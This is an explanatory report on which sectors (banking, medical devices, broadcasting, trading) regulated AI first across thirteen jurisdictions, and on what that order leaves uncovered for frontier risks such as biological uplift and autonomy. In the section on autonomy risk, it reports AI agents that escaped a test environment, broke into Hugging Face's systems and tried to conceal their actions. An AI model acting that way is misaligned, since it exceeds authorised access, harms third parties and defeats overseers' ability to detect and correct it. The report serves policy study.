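# Which sectors regulate AI first, and what that order leaves uncovered at the frontier

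## Sector regulators, economy-wide laws and frontier risks

The regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, official guidance and supervision that governments use to try to control how organisations build and use AI systems. Governments have two main ways to regulate AI. They can let bodies that already regulate one field, such as banking, medicine or broadcasting, apply their existing powers when firms in that field adopt AI, or they can pass a law specifically about AI that applies across all industries. In many countries, regulators of finance, health or media published the first official documents on AI, years before any general law.

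Leaving AI to sector regulators was easy to defend while most AI systems did one job. A banking regulator, for example, already handles the questions raised by a model that scores loan applications. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) points out that regulators had for years applied sector frameworks to single-task systems in employment, credit, housing and public benefits. A general-purpose model is harder to assign to one regulator, because it can do many tasks and firms in any industry can build it into their products. Two of the gravest dangers that people now discuss arise in the model itself: help with biological weapons, and systems that take harmful actions nobody authorised. The concern centres on frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

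### How a sector regulator gets its power

A sector regulator is a public body with powers over one field of activity. It has no general authority over companies, so it can regulate a firm only if something about the firm gives the regulator jurisdiction.

In finance that something is usually a licence. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) authorises firms that carry on certain financial activities as a business. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance for the FCA's board, explains that the FCA can regulate such an activity whether it is carried on by a bank, an insurer, a technology firm or even a dentist. An authorised firm must assign responsibilities to named senior managers, who are personally accountable for taking reasonable steps to prevent breaches.

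Medical regulators oversee AI through product approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a device may go on sale, and the makers of most AI devices have had to show that theirs is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The agency has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. As of mid-2026, none of them appears to use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

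Media regulators rely on content codes. British television and radio stations need a licence from Ofcom, the communications regulator, and must follow its code on matters such as accuracy in news. British newspapers don't need a licence, so they don't have to follow Ofcom's code.

A regulator's perimeter is the set of firms and activities over which it has legal power. The regulator can ask for a different perimeter but cannot redraw it. In Britain, Government and Parliament decide, as the FCA explains in its perimeter report of March 2026. Parliament has given the FCA powers to protect people's access to cash, for example, but none to secure other banking services, and the FCA regularly has to turn down requests to go further. In medicine, the perimeter depends largely on a product's intended purpose, meaning what the manufacturer intends it to do. This test is hard to apply to language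 models because the manufacturer's intent does not always determine what the model produces. The MHRA, Britain's medical regulator, raised this problem in its *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report*.

### Guidance, binding rules and economy-wide law

Official documents on AI vary widely in how binding they are. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) collects 101 of them from jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including an example at each level.

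Guidance sets out what a regulator expects but is not itself law. In 2026 the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued a guidance note that calls for qualified external parties to review the cybersecurity of licensed financial institutions' outside AI suppliers every year.

A binding rule is a statute or regulation with legal consequences for breaking it. For example, India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries require platforms to report certain criminal material to the authorities. A platform that fails to act loses safe harbour, which protects it from liability for what users post.

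An economy-wide AI law, which lawyers call a horizontal law, is a statute specifically about AI that applies regardless of industry. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 and South Korea's Framework Act of 2025 are examples.

Guidance can constrain firms more than its legal form suggests. None of the five financial documents in the collection is law, yet Schwab and colleagues classed 15 of their 21 provisions as enforceable. They attribute this to the supervisor's relationship with the firms. Unlike a ministry that publishes advice to the general public, a financial supervisor already has the firms on its register and talks to them routinely. A bank that disregards a guidance note can therefore expect questions at the next meeting, and in the Emirates it risks losing its licence.

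An economy-wide law also doesn't automatically cover the people who train models. The EU Act has one set of duties for high-risk uses of AI and another for suppliers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to suppliers of models with "systemic risk". A model is put in this class by default if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, though the supplier can contest this. Korea's threshold is ten times higher and comes with two further conditions, so a model between the two thresholds is in the EU's top class by default but not in Korea's.

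### One model in a bank, a hospital and a newsroom

The organisation that trains a model is its developer ("provider" in EU law). An organisation that uses the model in its own product or work is a deployer. Deployers often get the model through a cloud company or a specialist software maker.

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose language model by masking words in a large body of text and having the model fill the gaps. To do this well, the model forms an internal representation of language, which is also useful for tasks it wasn't trained on. The developer then refines the model and releases it through its own app and through cloud companies. Other firms can adapt the model without knowing how it was built. Wang and colleagues note that the developer need not know what those firms are adapting it for.

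Suppose a British bank uses the model to answer mortgage customers. The FCA can question the bank and hold a named manager to account. It may also have some power over the bank's suppliers. The Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability or confidence, and the financial regulators can then demand information from it, assess its resilience and make rules for it. The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and cover Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Three of those groups also train models, but the Treasury designated them as cloud and technology providers, and the oversight covers only their systemic services to the financial sector, according to the notes to the UK Government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The EU designated 19 technology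 firms under its own scheme in November 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026).

A model developer could in principle join the British list, since the scheme is technology-neutral. In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee called for something similar, the designation of the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Even then, regulators would be checking whether the service stays up and recovers from disruption, which is very different from checking what information about pathogens the model can provide.

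If a mortgage customer asks a general-purpose chatbot instead of the bank, the FCA treats the exchange as outside its regulatory perimeter, though that perimeter probably covers a model deployed specifically to give financial advice.

In an American hospital, the same model might be part of a tool that advises on treatment. The FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026. Under one approach in the paper, the agency would evaluate the finished device as patients or clinicians encounter it, "and not the foundation model standing alone" (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). (A foundation model here means a general-purpose model.) The device maker may know little about how the developer trained, tested or updated the model, as the law firm Hall Render warned in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device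 Oversight* (2026). The developer can also change the model on its own initiative. Under another idea in the FDA paper, developers could submit a confidential file for the agency's reviewers to consult. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that the file would be voluntary and that the device maker would still have to prove safety and effectiveness independently. The MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026) acknowledges that not every AI tool in healthcare meets the definition of a medical device, so some tools never enter this kind of review.

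Ofcom can act against a British broadcaster that airs a false story, even if an AI model drafted it, but the broadcaster's licence gives Ofcom no say over how the model was trained. Content regulation shows the same mismatch between where a model is developed and where its harms appear. Schwab and colleagues observe that a developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce sexual imagery of children, while the images may appear wherever people can use the model.

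| Where people use the model | Within the sector regulator's reach | Beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | The bank, its named managers, and a designated supplier's services to finance | The developer's choices about training and release; general chatbots that customers consult directly |
| Hospital | The maker of a medical device, and the device as configured for use | The developer, unless it sells a device itself; tools that do not count as devices |
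| Newsroom | A licensed broadcaster and what it airs | The developer; in Britain, newspapers |

Sector rules also put some pressure on AI developers through their customers. A bank that must answer for its suppliers will put demands into its contracts, and a developer that wants banks as customers has a reason to meet them. This is a strength of the sector approach, and it may work well for reliability or data security. It seems much weaker for dangers to people outside the contract. For example, a bank has little commercial reason to pay for tests of whether its mortgage assistant could also help someone culture a virus.

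### Biological uplift and autonomy risk

Biological uplift is the added ability a model gives a person to make or use a biological weapon, compared with what they could do without it. A model that recites a textbook provides little uplift to someone who owns the textbook, but one that works out why an experiment keeps failing might provide a lot. Measuring uplift therefore requires a test with a baseline, which few official documents call for. Schwab and colleagues found that two of 136 provisions on evaluating AI mention human uplift testing.

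Autonomy risk, the risk that an AI system takes harmful actions nobody authorised or resists correction or shutdown, has become less hypothetical. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes how AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks themselves) got out of a test environment in the summer of 2026. The agents, which ran on an OpenAI model, reached the internet, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, and tried to hide what they had done. This happened during the developer's own evaluation, so sector regulators had no deployer, such as a bank or hospital, to contact.

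Both risks arise before anyone applies the model to a sector, because training produces the underlying abilities and every product built on the model inherits them. A hospital can add filters to its own copy, but this does not change what the model can do for another customer. The abilities are also hard to spot from any single application, since users of a mortgage assistant, for example, have no reason to ask it about pathogens. Deployment also affects the risks. An agent with access to a payment system can do damage that it could not do otherwise, and the safeguards developers add after training reduce misuse but do not always prevent it.

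Wang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the generality of AI models. They argue that one model serves so many purposes that its uses share no common regulatory goal. In their view, rules aimed at the model end up broad but shallow, because they must rely mostly on technical measures such as size or training compute, which predict harm poorly. They would prefer regulators to target uses and impacts, and to look for controls along the whole chain of events that leads to a harm.

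The argument for regulating uses is persuasive for its own examples, which include hiring, lending, legal drafting and children's stories, because each has people who know the field and, usually, a body of law. It fits the two frontier risks less well. Someone building a biological weapon holds no licence that a regulator could withdraw, so a use-based approach has to rely on criminal law and on other controls, such as checks on who can buy genetic material. These may be the better defence against biological misuse. But in the OpenAI case, the agents went outside the use their operators had set for them, so it is hard to see what use a regulator would have targeted.

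### What it takes to own a risk

Many public bodies take an interest in these dangers, but a body is responsible for a risk only if it has a mandate for that risk, a way to learn of it, and the power to make the developer act before harm occurs.

A body can have one or two of these and still fall short. The FCA has strong powers over banks but no mandate over weapons. Britain's AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models before and after release, knows far more about the dangers. But it has no statutory mandate, sees the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot compel a developer to change one. Knowledge and authority are often separated in this way. Schwab and colleagues found evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, but only the EU has one that can act on its findings, the European AI Office.

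Sector regulators learn about problems through reporting duties that legislators designed for other events, such as data breaches, service outages and suspicious transactions. If an AI failure causes none of these, there may be no duty to report it, however serious it is.

The words "before harm occurs" make the test demanding. They are included because compensation is of little use after a harm such as the release of an engineered pathogen. Financial regulation, by contrast, can tolerate a fair number of mistakes because an ombudsman can order compensation afterwards.

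Two questions remain. The first is which regulators acted first on AI, and why they moved faster than legislatures. The second is whether that order leaves no one responsible for biological uplift and autonomy risk. Answering the first may not settle the second. Early guidance for banks might not have affected whether anyone took responsibility for frontier models, and the laws aimed at frontier developers in 2025 and 2026 might have assigned responsibility for these risks.

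## Before 2017: older rules for bank models, trading algorithms and medical software

Sector regulators were supervising algorithms long before they published anything about AI. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, issued examination guidance on credit-scoring models. In 2000 it added guidance on checking models in general, and in 2011 it wrote much fuller guidance with the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

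Whether this counts as AI regulation depends partly on how AI is defined. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024) warn in *Regulating AI in the financial sector* that a broad definition can include basic statistical models that financial firms have used for years. Under such a definition, AI regulation in American banking is almost thirty years old.

### Models in American banks

The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number, defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". This definition covers both bond-pricing formulas and machine-learning systems that score payments for fraud. It also covers methods based on expert judgement if their output is a number.

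The guidance is about "model risk", the potential for bad consequences when people base decisions on incorrect or misused model outputs. Misuse matters because even a sound model can do damage if a bank applies it to a product or market it wasn't built for.

Under SR 11-7, a bank starts by writing down what the model is for. The developers then document the theory and data behind it and test it under a range of conditions, including extreme ones. Validators check the model before the bank relies on it. They should generally have no part in building or using the model and no stake in whether it passes. Developers can do some of the checking, but someone independent has to review their work critically.

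The regulators wanted "effective challenge", which requires independence, technical competence and enough influence to get a model changed. If the validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should keep the model out of use or allow it only under tight constraints until the deficiencies are fixed.

After launch, the bank continues to monitor the model's performance and reviews the model at least once a year. It also keeps a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired, which records each model's purpose, inputs, any restrictions on its use and the people responsible for it. The board of directors is ultimately responsible for this work but usually delegates it to senior managers, who report back on significant risks. They have to assess models together as well as individually, because models that share a mistaken assumption can fail at the same time.

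The same expectations apply when a bank buys a model from a supplier. The bank should obtain the supplier's test results and evidence of how the model was developed, then validate its own use of the model. If the supplier keeps the code secret, the bank can still vary the inputs and compare the outputs with those of other models. It should also have a plan in case the supplier withdraws the product.

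### A credit-scoring model goes through validation

Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate how likely a personal loan applicant is to default within a year. It trains the model on loans from the past five years and plans to refuse anyone whose estimated risk is above 10%.

The validator begins with the data. The bank has repayment records for its borrowers but not for the people it turned down, so the model may be least reliable for the kind of applicant the bank used to refuse. If the five years were prosperous, the data also contain little about how borrowers behave in a recession. The validator records both limitations.

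The validator next runs a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see how the output changes. If a 1% rise in an applicant's income moves the estimated risk from 4% to 12%, the model is probably unstable. The validator can also compare the estimates with a credit bureau's scores. A disagreement needs explaining but doesn't prove the new model wrong, because the bureau's score is also a prediction.

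A year after the bank makes loans using the model, the validator can compare the model's forecasts with what happened, which is called back-testing. If the model gave each of 2,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, it predicted 40 defaults. If that estimate is right and defaults are independent of one another, the standard deviation is √(2,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 6.3, so the actual number should fall between roughly 28 and 52 about 95% of the time.

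If 70 borrowers default, chance is a poor explanation. But defaults aren't independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at once, so the validator has to work out whether the economy or the model is to blame. The model might also still rank borrowers correctly, with the riskier groups defaulting more often. The bank could then use it to rank applicants, but the 10% cut-off would let in riskier people than the bank intended.

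The bank can then recalibrate the model and have someone independent review the change, restrict the model to small loans, or withdraw it. The bank also tracks overrides, the cases in which loan officers go against the model. If the officers' decisions consistently turn out better than the model's, the model probably leaves out something they can see.

A model could pass every back-test and still break the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since the 1970s, this law has barred US lenders from refusing credit because of an applicant's race or sex, and has required them to be able to give refused applicants the main reasons.

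### The 2026 replacement for SR 11-7

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter and looser text. The FDIC had adopted the original guidance in 2017.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps validation and effective challenge but covers only "complex" quantitative methods. It excludes simple arithmetic and fixed-rule software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the Federal Reserve and the OCC originally set no size threshold, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes. The guidance drops the general expectation of a yearly review, and its governance section no longer mentions the board. Banks will not face supervisory criticism just for not following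 the guidance, but the agencies can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the change, also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning credit score. Sullivan & Cromwell stress that the exclusion doesn't exempt generative tools from supervision, since banks' general duties to manage risk still apply. Generative tools are also harder to test, though the agencies don't give this as their reason. A bank can later compare the loan model's probability with a repayment record, but a chatbot answers thousands of different questions, with no single outcome to test the answers against.

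The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners that applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. The title is essentially the agency's new term for AI, taken from an executive order. Examiners can use the framework to consider what a system may do, what would happen if it failed, and who oversees it. The OCC gives more weight to consequences and autonomy than to technical sophistication. For example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

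This is a sensible way to rank risks inside a bank, but it is less demanding than the old model guidance because, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

### Trading algorithms and the power to stop them

A faulty trading algorithm can lose money within minutes, while a faulty credit model usually does so over months. Market regulators therefore added the ability to halt an algorithm immediately, which the bank guidance did not emphasise.

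India's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), issued its *Broad Guidelines on Algorithmic Trading* in March 2012. The guidelines cover any order generated by automated execution logic, however simple. A broker needs the stock exchange's permission before offering algorithmic trading, and the exchange first tests whether the broker's systems have the required controls, including limits on the price, quantity and value of orders. An algorithm must also account for the orders it has already sent before sending more, and it must stop automatically if it enters a loop or a "runaway situation".

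The exchange must be able to identify malfunctioning algorithms, have them shut down and remove their outstanding orders. In an emergency it can shut down the broker's terminal. Brokers have to monitor their algorithms in real time, report unexpected behaviour to the exchange immediately and tell it about any modifications. A year later, SEBI's *Broad guidelines on Algorithmic Trading* (2013) required an audit of these systems every six months.

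On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers, and obsolete code on that server flooded the market with unintended orders.

The European Union made similar controls binding through its second Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which it adopted in 2014 and applied from January 2018. Article 17 requires firms that use algorithmic trading to notify regulators, test and monitor their trading systems, and prevent erroneous orders. The home regulator can demand a description of a firm's strategies, limits and tests, and can ask for further information at any time.

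The European Commission's delegated regulation supplementing Directive 2014/65/EU (2016) requires a firm to test a trading algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems before deployment, partly to ensure that it "does not behave in an unintended manner". A person designated by senior management must authorise the launch. Every year the firm must validate its systems and stress-test them with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

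The European rules also require a "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders at every trading venue. The firm must also be able to shut down the algorithm without disrupting the market. This takes planning, because an algorithm that stops halfway through a strategy can leave positions that someone has to manage. Supervisors have continued to check such controls. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, drew on a joint review of pre-trade controls in 2024 when it briefed national authorities on algorithmic trading.

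Of the older rules, those for trading algorithms come closest to addressing autonomy risk. They require a way to stop software that acts in ways its owner didn't intend. But stopping a trading algorithm is comparatively easy because its orders have to pass through the firm's systems and a trading venue, either of which can block them. An AI agent with access to the open internet is harder to stop because its actions don't all have to pass through any single system.

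### Software as a medical device

Medical regulators began regulating software under the definition of a medical device, which depends on what a product is for. Since 1976, the FDA has had broad powers to review devices before sale, and it has treated software intended to diagnose or treat disease as a device. At first, most of the software it dealt with was built into machines. The danger of faulty software became clear between 1985 and 1987, when the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine with serious software faults, gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died.

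In 2007 the EU amended its law to make clear that software alone, such as a program running on an ordinary computer, could be a medical device. In 2013 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, defined "software as a medical device" as software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device.

Classifying medical software starts with the manufacturer's statement of intended use, which helps determine the risk class. A program that stores X-rays and one that marks possible tumours on them may handle the same images, but a mistake by the second could lead a doctor to miss a cancer. In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum proposed four categories based on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software's output determines what happens next. Software that diagnoses a critical condition falls in the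 top category, and software that offers background information about a minor one falls in the bottom.

A device's risk class affects how much evidence its manufacturer needs before selling it. In the United States, most low-risk devices need no advance FDA review. Makers of medium-risk devices usually show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, as the makers of most AI devices later did. The highest class generally requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. In 1998, almost two decades before regulators began publishing guidance specifically on AI, the FDA approved ImageChecker, which marked suspicious areas on mammograms for a radiologist to look at again.

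After a device is sold, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again, so the regulator can learn about dangerous faults before they injure anyone.

In December 2016, the US Congress excluded from medical device regulation some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, provided that the clinicians can independently review the basis for the advice.

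### Broadcasting codes and press councils

Media authorities regulated what reached the audience and who was responsible for it, but they had no comparable system for testing software. In Britain, Ofcom could order a broadcaster that breached its code to air a correction or pay a fine, and in serious cases could revoke its licence. In 2012 it revoked the licence of Press TV, an Iranian state channel, after finding that editorial control was exercised from Tehran rather than by the licence holder.

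Newspapers generally faced weaker oversight. The Press Council of India is a statutory body, but it can only warn, admonish or censure a newspaper. The German Press Council is a voluntary body set up by the industry, and its main sanction is a public reprimand.

These arrangements covered automated writing without any new rule. In 2014 the Associated Press, an American news agency, began using software to write stories about company earnings, and it remained responsible for any factual errors in them.

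### A known purpose, a known firm and a recognised harm

A validator cannot back-test a loan model until the bank has said what the model should predict, and a medical regulator cannot classify a program without knowing its intended use. Trading controls depend less on a system's purpose. A price limit blocks any order priced outside a set range, whatever strategy produced it, so such controls may be easier to apply to general-purpose systems than validation against a single task.

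The older rules also depend on there being a firm that the authority can identify and hold to account. Under the EU's trading rules, an investment firm remains fully responsible for software it buys, just as an American bank had to validate its supplier's models. The regulator does not have to trace who wrote the code, but it oversees the supplier only indirectly, through the firm. Crisanto and colleagues found in 2024 that some jurisdictions had moved towards overseeing technology suppliers directly, while most still relied on financial firms to manage them.

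Finally, the harm has to be one that the regulator's law already recognises, such as a bank's losses, a disorderly market, an injured patient or a misleading broadcast. The American bank guidance narrowed its definition of model risk from the potential for adverse consequences in 2011 to the potential for adverse *financial* consequences in 2026. Even if the guidance covered generative AI, a bank's chatbot that helped someone make a biological weapon would present a model risk only to the extent that it could cost money.

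## 2017 to 2025: the first AI guidance, sector by sector and country by country

In November 2017, South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety published a guideline for reviewing medical devices that use AI. The ministry later described it in *An Introduction of Korean Regulations on Digital Medical Device* (2020) as the world's first approval standard for the functions and clinical trials of such devices. The date is fairly certain because Korean officials listed the guideline in a March 2018 presentation to the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2018).

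The claim to be first is less certain. *Trends in the Approval and Quality Management of Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices* (2022), a review with contributors from the same ministry, concludes that Korea started later than the United States and the EU but caught up quickly. It cites a December 2016 American statute that eased device approval and a July 2017 FDA digital health plan. Neither was mainly about AI, so who came first depends on what counts as an AI document.

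### The order in thirteen jurisdictions

For each field, the table below gives the earliest identified document with a provision specifically about AI. Some of these documents come from ministries or industry bodies, and several are only discussion papers. The last column covers economy-wide AI laws adopted by the end of 2025. A dash means that the table gives no date, though the country may still have had such a document.

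| Jurisdiction | Finance | Health | Media | Economy-wide AI law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | July 2021: guideline | November 2017: device guideline | — | December 2024, in force January 2026 |
| Singapore | November 2018: fairness principles | 2020: AI section in device guidelines | — | None |
| Hong Kong | November 2019: principles for banks | — | — | None |
| China | April 2018: article in asset-management rules | July 2019: review criteria for deep-learning devices | November 2019: rule on synthetic audio and video | None, though 2023 measures cover public generative AI services |
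| Japan | March 2025: discussion paper | May 2019: criteria for AI imaging tools | — | May 2025 |
| India | January 2019: reporting circular | March 2023: ethics guidelines | — | None |
| Indonesia | Late 2023: code for financial technology firms | — | January 2025: press council guidelines | None |
| Israel | Late 2024: interim report | — | — | None |
| Qatar | September 2024: central bank rules | — | — | None |
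| European Union | January 2020: banking authority report | July 2023: medicines agency draft paper | — | June 2024 |
| United Kingdom | October 2022: discussion paper | September 2018: health department code | April 2023: Ofcom note to broadcasters | None |
| United States (federal) | March 2021: request for information | April 2019: FDA discussion paper | — | None |
| Brazil | — | March 2022: AI clause in software device rule | February 2024: electoral court rule on campaign content | None, though the Senate passed a bill in December 2024 |

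In every row, a body responsible for one field published something on AI before the legislature passed an economy-wide law. But only three of the thirteen had such a law by the end of 2025, and a discussion paper is much easier to produce than a statute.

Health came first in South Korea, Japan, Britain, the United States and Brazil. Finance came first in Singapore, China, India, Indonesia and the EU. Media came first in none of the thirteen jurisdictions, and apart from China's rule, the media documents date from 2023 or later, after ChatGPT had made text easy to generate. The usual claim that finance, health and media moved early is therefore much more accurate for finance and health than for media.

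It also leaves out transport. In June 2011 Nevada passed a law requiring its motor vehicle department to write rules for driverless cars and defining artificial intelligence. This binding statute about AI in one sector came six years before the Korean guideline.

### General guidance was often just as early

Comparing sector guidance with economy-wide law conflates a document's breadth with its legal force. The sectors' lead is much smaller when their guidance is compared with economy-wide guidance.

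Britain's Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law in every industry. It published a long paper on big data, AI and machine learning in March 2017, eighteen months before the health department's code and more than five years before the financial regulators' discussion paper. In October 2018 an international conference of privacy commissioners endorsed six principles for AI, and a month later Singapore announced principles for finance. Cassidy, Birch and colleagues (2019) treated both as part of the same global trend towards ethical data use.

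Japan issued general AI guidance before sector guidance, the reverse of the expected order. In July 2017, a government panel published draft guidelines for AI research and development across all industries. Criteria for AI imaging tools followed in 2019. The Financial Services Agency did not publish its discussion paper until March 2025, months before Parliament passed the AI Promotion Act. In a law.asia chapter on Japan, the lawyers Harold Godsoe and Tatsuro Terada write that "general AI guidelines are being translated into sector-specific expectations".

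The EU also began with a general document. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI in April 2019, nine months before the European Banking Authority's report. Israel's government adopted a national AI policy in December 2023, and its interim report on AI in finance came about a year later. The policy favoured regulation by sector, so a central document prompted the sector work.

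In Indonesia, general and sector guidance arrived at about the same time. Gunadi's *Building trust in the algorithm* explains that the country has no AI statute, but that the communications ministry issued a circular on AI ethics for businesses in 2023. The Financial Services Authority has published a code for financial technology firms and separate governance guidance for banks. The press council's guidelines for journalists followed in January 2025.

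In Hong Kong, the bank regulator went first, publishing its AI principles in November 2019. The privacy commissioner's guidance on AI for all organisations followed in August 2021. In Singapore, the financial and general guidance came out within months of each other. The data protection commission issued a discussion paper on AI in June 2018, the financial regulator published its principles that November, and the general Model AI Governance Framework appeared in January 2019. Hogan Lovells summarise the framework's two guiding ideas as explainable, transparent and fair decisions, and AI centred on people. The finance principles share much of this content.

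### What the early documents expected of firms

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published its FEAT principles on 12 November 2018. FEAT stands for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, and the principles apply to decisions that financial firms make using AI or data analytics. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority of Singapore Introduces New FEAT Principles* (2018) reproduces the announcement.

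The text, reprinted in the ITU's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, starts with fairness. A firm should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups through such decisions unless it can justify them, and it should be able to justify using a personal attribute as an input. For example, an insurer that uses a model to charge one age group more would need to justify both the higher price and the use of age in the model. Firms should also regularly review their data and models for accuracy. If a customer asks for a review of a decision and supplies new, verified information, the firm should take that information into account.

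MAS did not intend the principles to be prescriptive, as OpenGov Asia noted at the time. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Meet FEAT* (2018) reported that they were believed to be the first such guidelines from any central bank or financial regulator. They may well have been the first document devoted to the subject, but in April 2018 China's central bank and other financial authorities had included an article on AI in new rules for asset managers. Firms had to file the main parameters of their AI models with regulators and intervene manually if flawed or overly similar algorithms caused herd behaviour that threatened the market.

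After surveying banks in the third quarter of 2019, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's bank regulator, sent them the twelve principles in its *High-level Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The board and senior managers remain accountable for every decision that AI makes. Banks should validate a model before using it, preferably with independent involvement, and keep audit logs so that someone can investigate when a decision goes wrong. AI applications should be explainable to everyone concerned, with "no black-box excuse", though the level of explanation can vary with the application's importance.

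Much of this resembles the older American guidance on bank models, and most of the additions concern customers. A bank should check that its AI does not discriminate against any group of consumers, and should tell customers that a service is powered by AI before providing it. Four days later the HKMA sent a second circular, on consumer protection. Among other things, it told banks to make requests for consent to use personal data as clear as possible (HKMA 2019). The ITU's *U4SSC Case study Hong Kong, China* lists governance, fairness and transparency among the circular's guiding principles.

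The last of the twelve principles is relevant to autonomy risk. The HKMA warned that even robust AI can produce unintended outcomes, and expected banks to be able to suspend an application promptly and fall back on people or conventional processes. This covers a bank's own chatbot or fraud filter, but not the developer's training and testing.

The HKMA kept its 2019 principles broad because it thought rigid requirements might hold back the technology. When banks became interested in generative AI, HKMA (2024) still referred them to those principles for guidance on managing risk, with an update to follow.

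South Korea's Financial Services Commission set what it called a minimum standard in *FSC Introduces Guideline on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services* (2021). Firms using AI to serve customers had to adopt ethical principles, put one internal body in charge of the whole process, and monitor risks such as privacy breaches. The same safety measures applied to services that contractors ran for them. In April 2023 the commission added a check on credit bureaus that use AI for scoring. Its *FSC Introduces Verification System for AI-driven Credit Scoring Model* (2023) describes a review of the bureaus' data handling and choice of algorithm.

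### The FDA's plan for devices that keep learning

A device maker can retrain an AI product after a medical regulator has cleared it, and the regulator may then no longer know how well the product works. The financial principles barely touched this technical problem. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a discussion paper from April 2019, addresses it.

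The FDA distinguished "locked" algorithms, which give the same result whenever they receive the same input, from adaptive ones, which change through a defined learning process. An adaptive algorithm might give different results for the same scan in March and June. The AI devices the agency had authorised until then were typically locked, and its existing rules would have required a new review for many later changes to the algorithm.

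The maker of a program that looks for signs of breast cancer on mammograms might retrain it on more images so that it misses fewer tumours, which changes only its performance. The maker might make it compatible with another manufacturer's scanners, which changes its inputs. Or the maker might start marketing its output as a definitive diagnosis instead of an aid to the doctor. That changes the intended use and generally raises the risk, because doctors would rely on the program more heavily.

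The FDA proposed that manufacturers describe in advance which changes they expect to make to a device and how they will test them. If the agency accepted the plan, the manufacturer could make changes within the plan's limits without seeking approval for each one, but would still have to monitor how the device performed in real use.

Covington's *FDA Outlines Proposed Framework for Regulating Artificial Intelligence Software* (2019) called this document the agency's first policy document on a possible approach to AI devices. The FDA stressed that it was not even draft guidance and that Congress might need to grant the agency more powers. The FDA's January 2021 action plan promised draft guidance on plans for future changes. Congress supplied the legal authority in December 2022, and the FDA issued the final guidance in December 2024. The law firm King & Spalding noted that the guidance encourages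 manufacturers to use the agency's programme for early feedback.

A sector regulator can publish first and still be slow to finish. More than five and a half years passed between the discussion paper and the final guidance, and in that time the EU proposed, negotiated and adopted its entire AI Act.

### China's rule on synthetic audio and video

China's media rule was binding from the start. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued it with the culture ministry and the broadcasting regulator on 18 November 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2020 (Mok, 2020, *Provisions for the Administration of Online Audio and Video Information Services*).

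Anyone who used AI or virtual reality to make unreal audio or video had to label it prominently, and nobody could use these technologies to create or spread fake news. The regulator singled out deepfakes, realistic videos of people saying or doing things they never did. The Japan Times (2019) reported that a breach could be a criminal offence. Platforms had to verify users' identities, as China Justice Observer explains, and set up a mechanism for refuting rumours.

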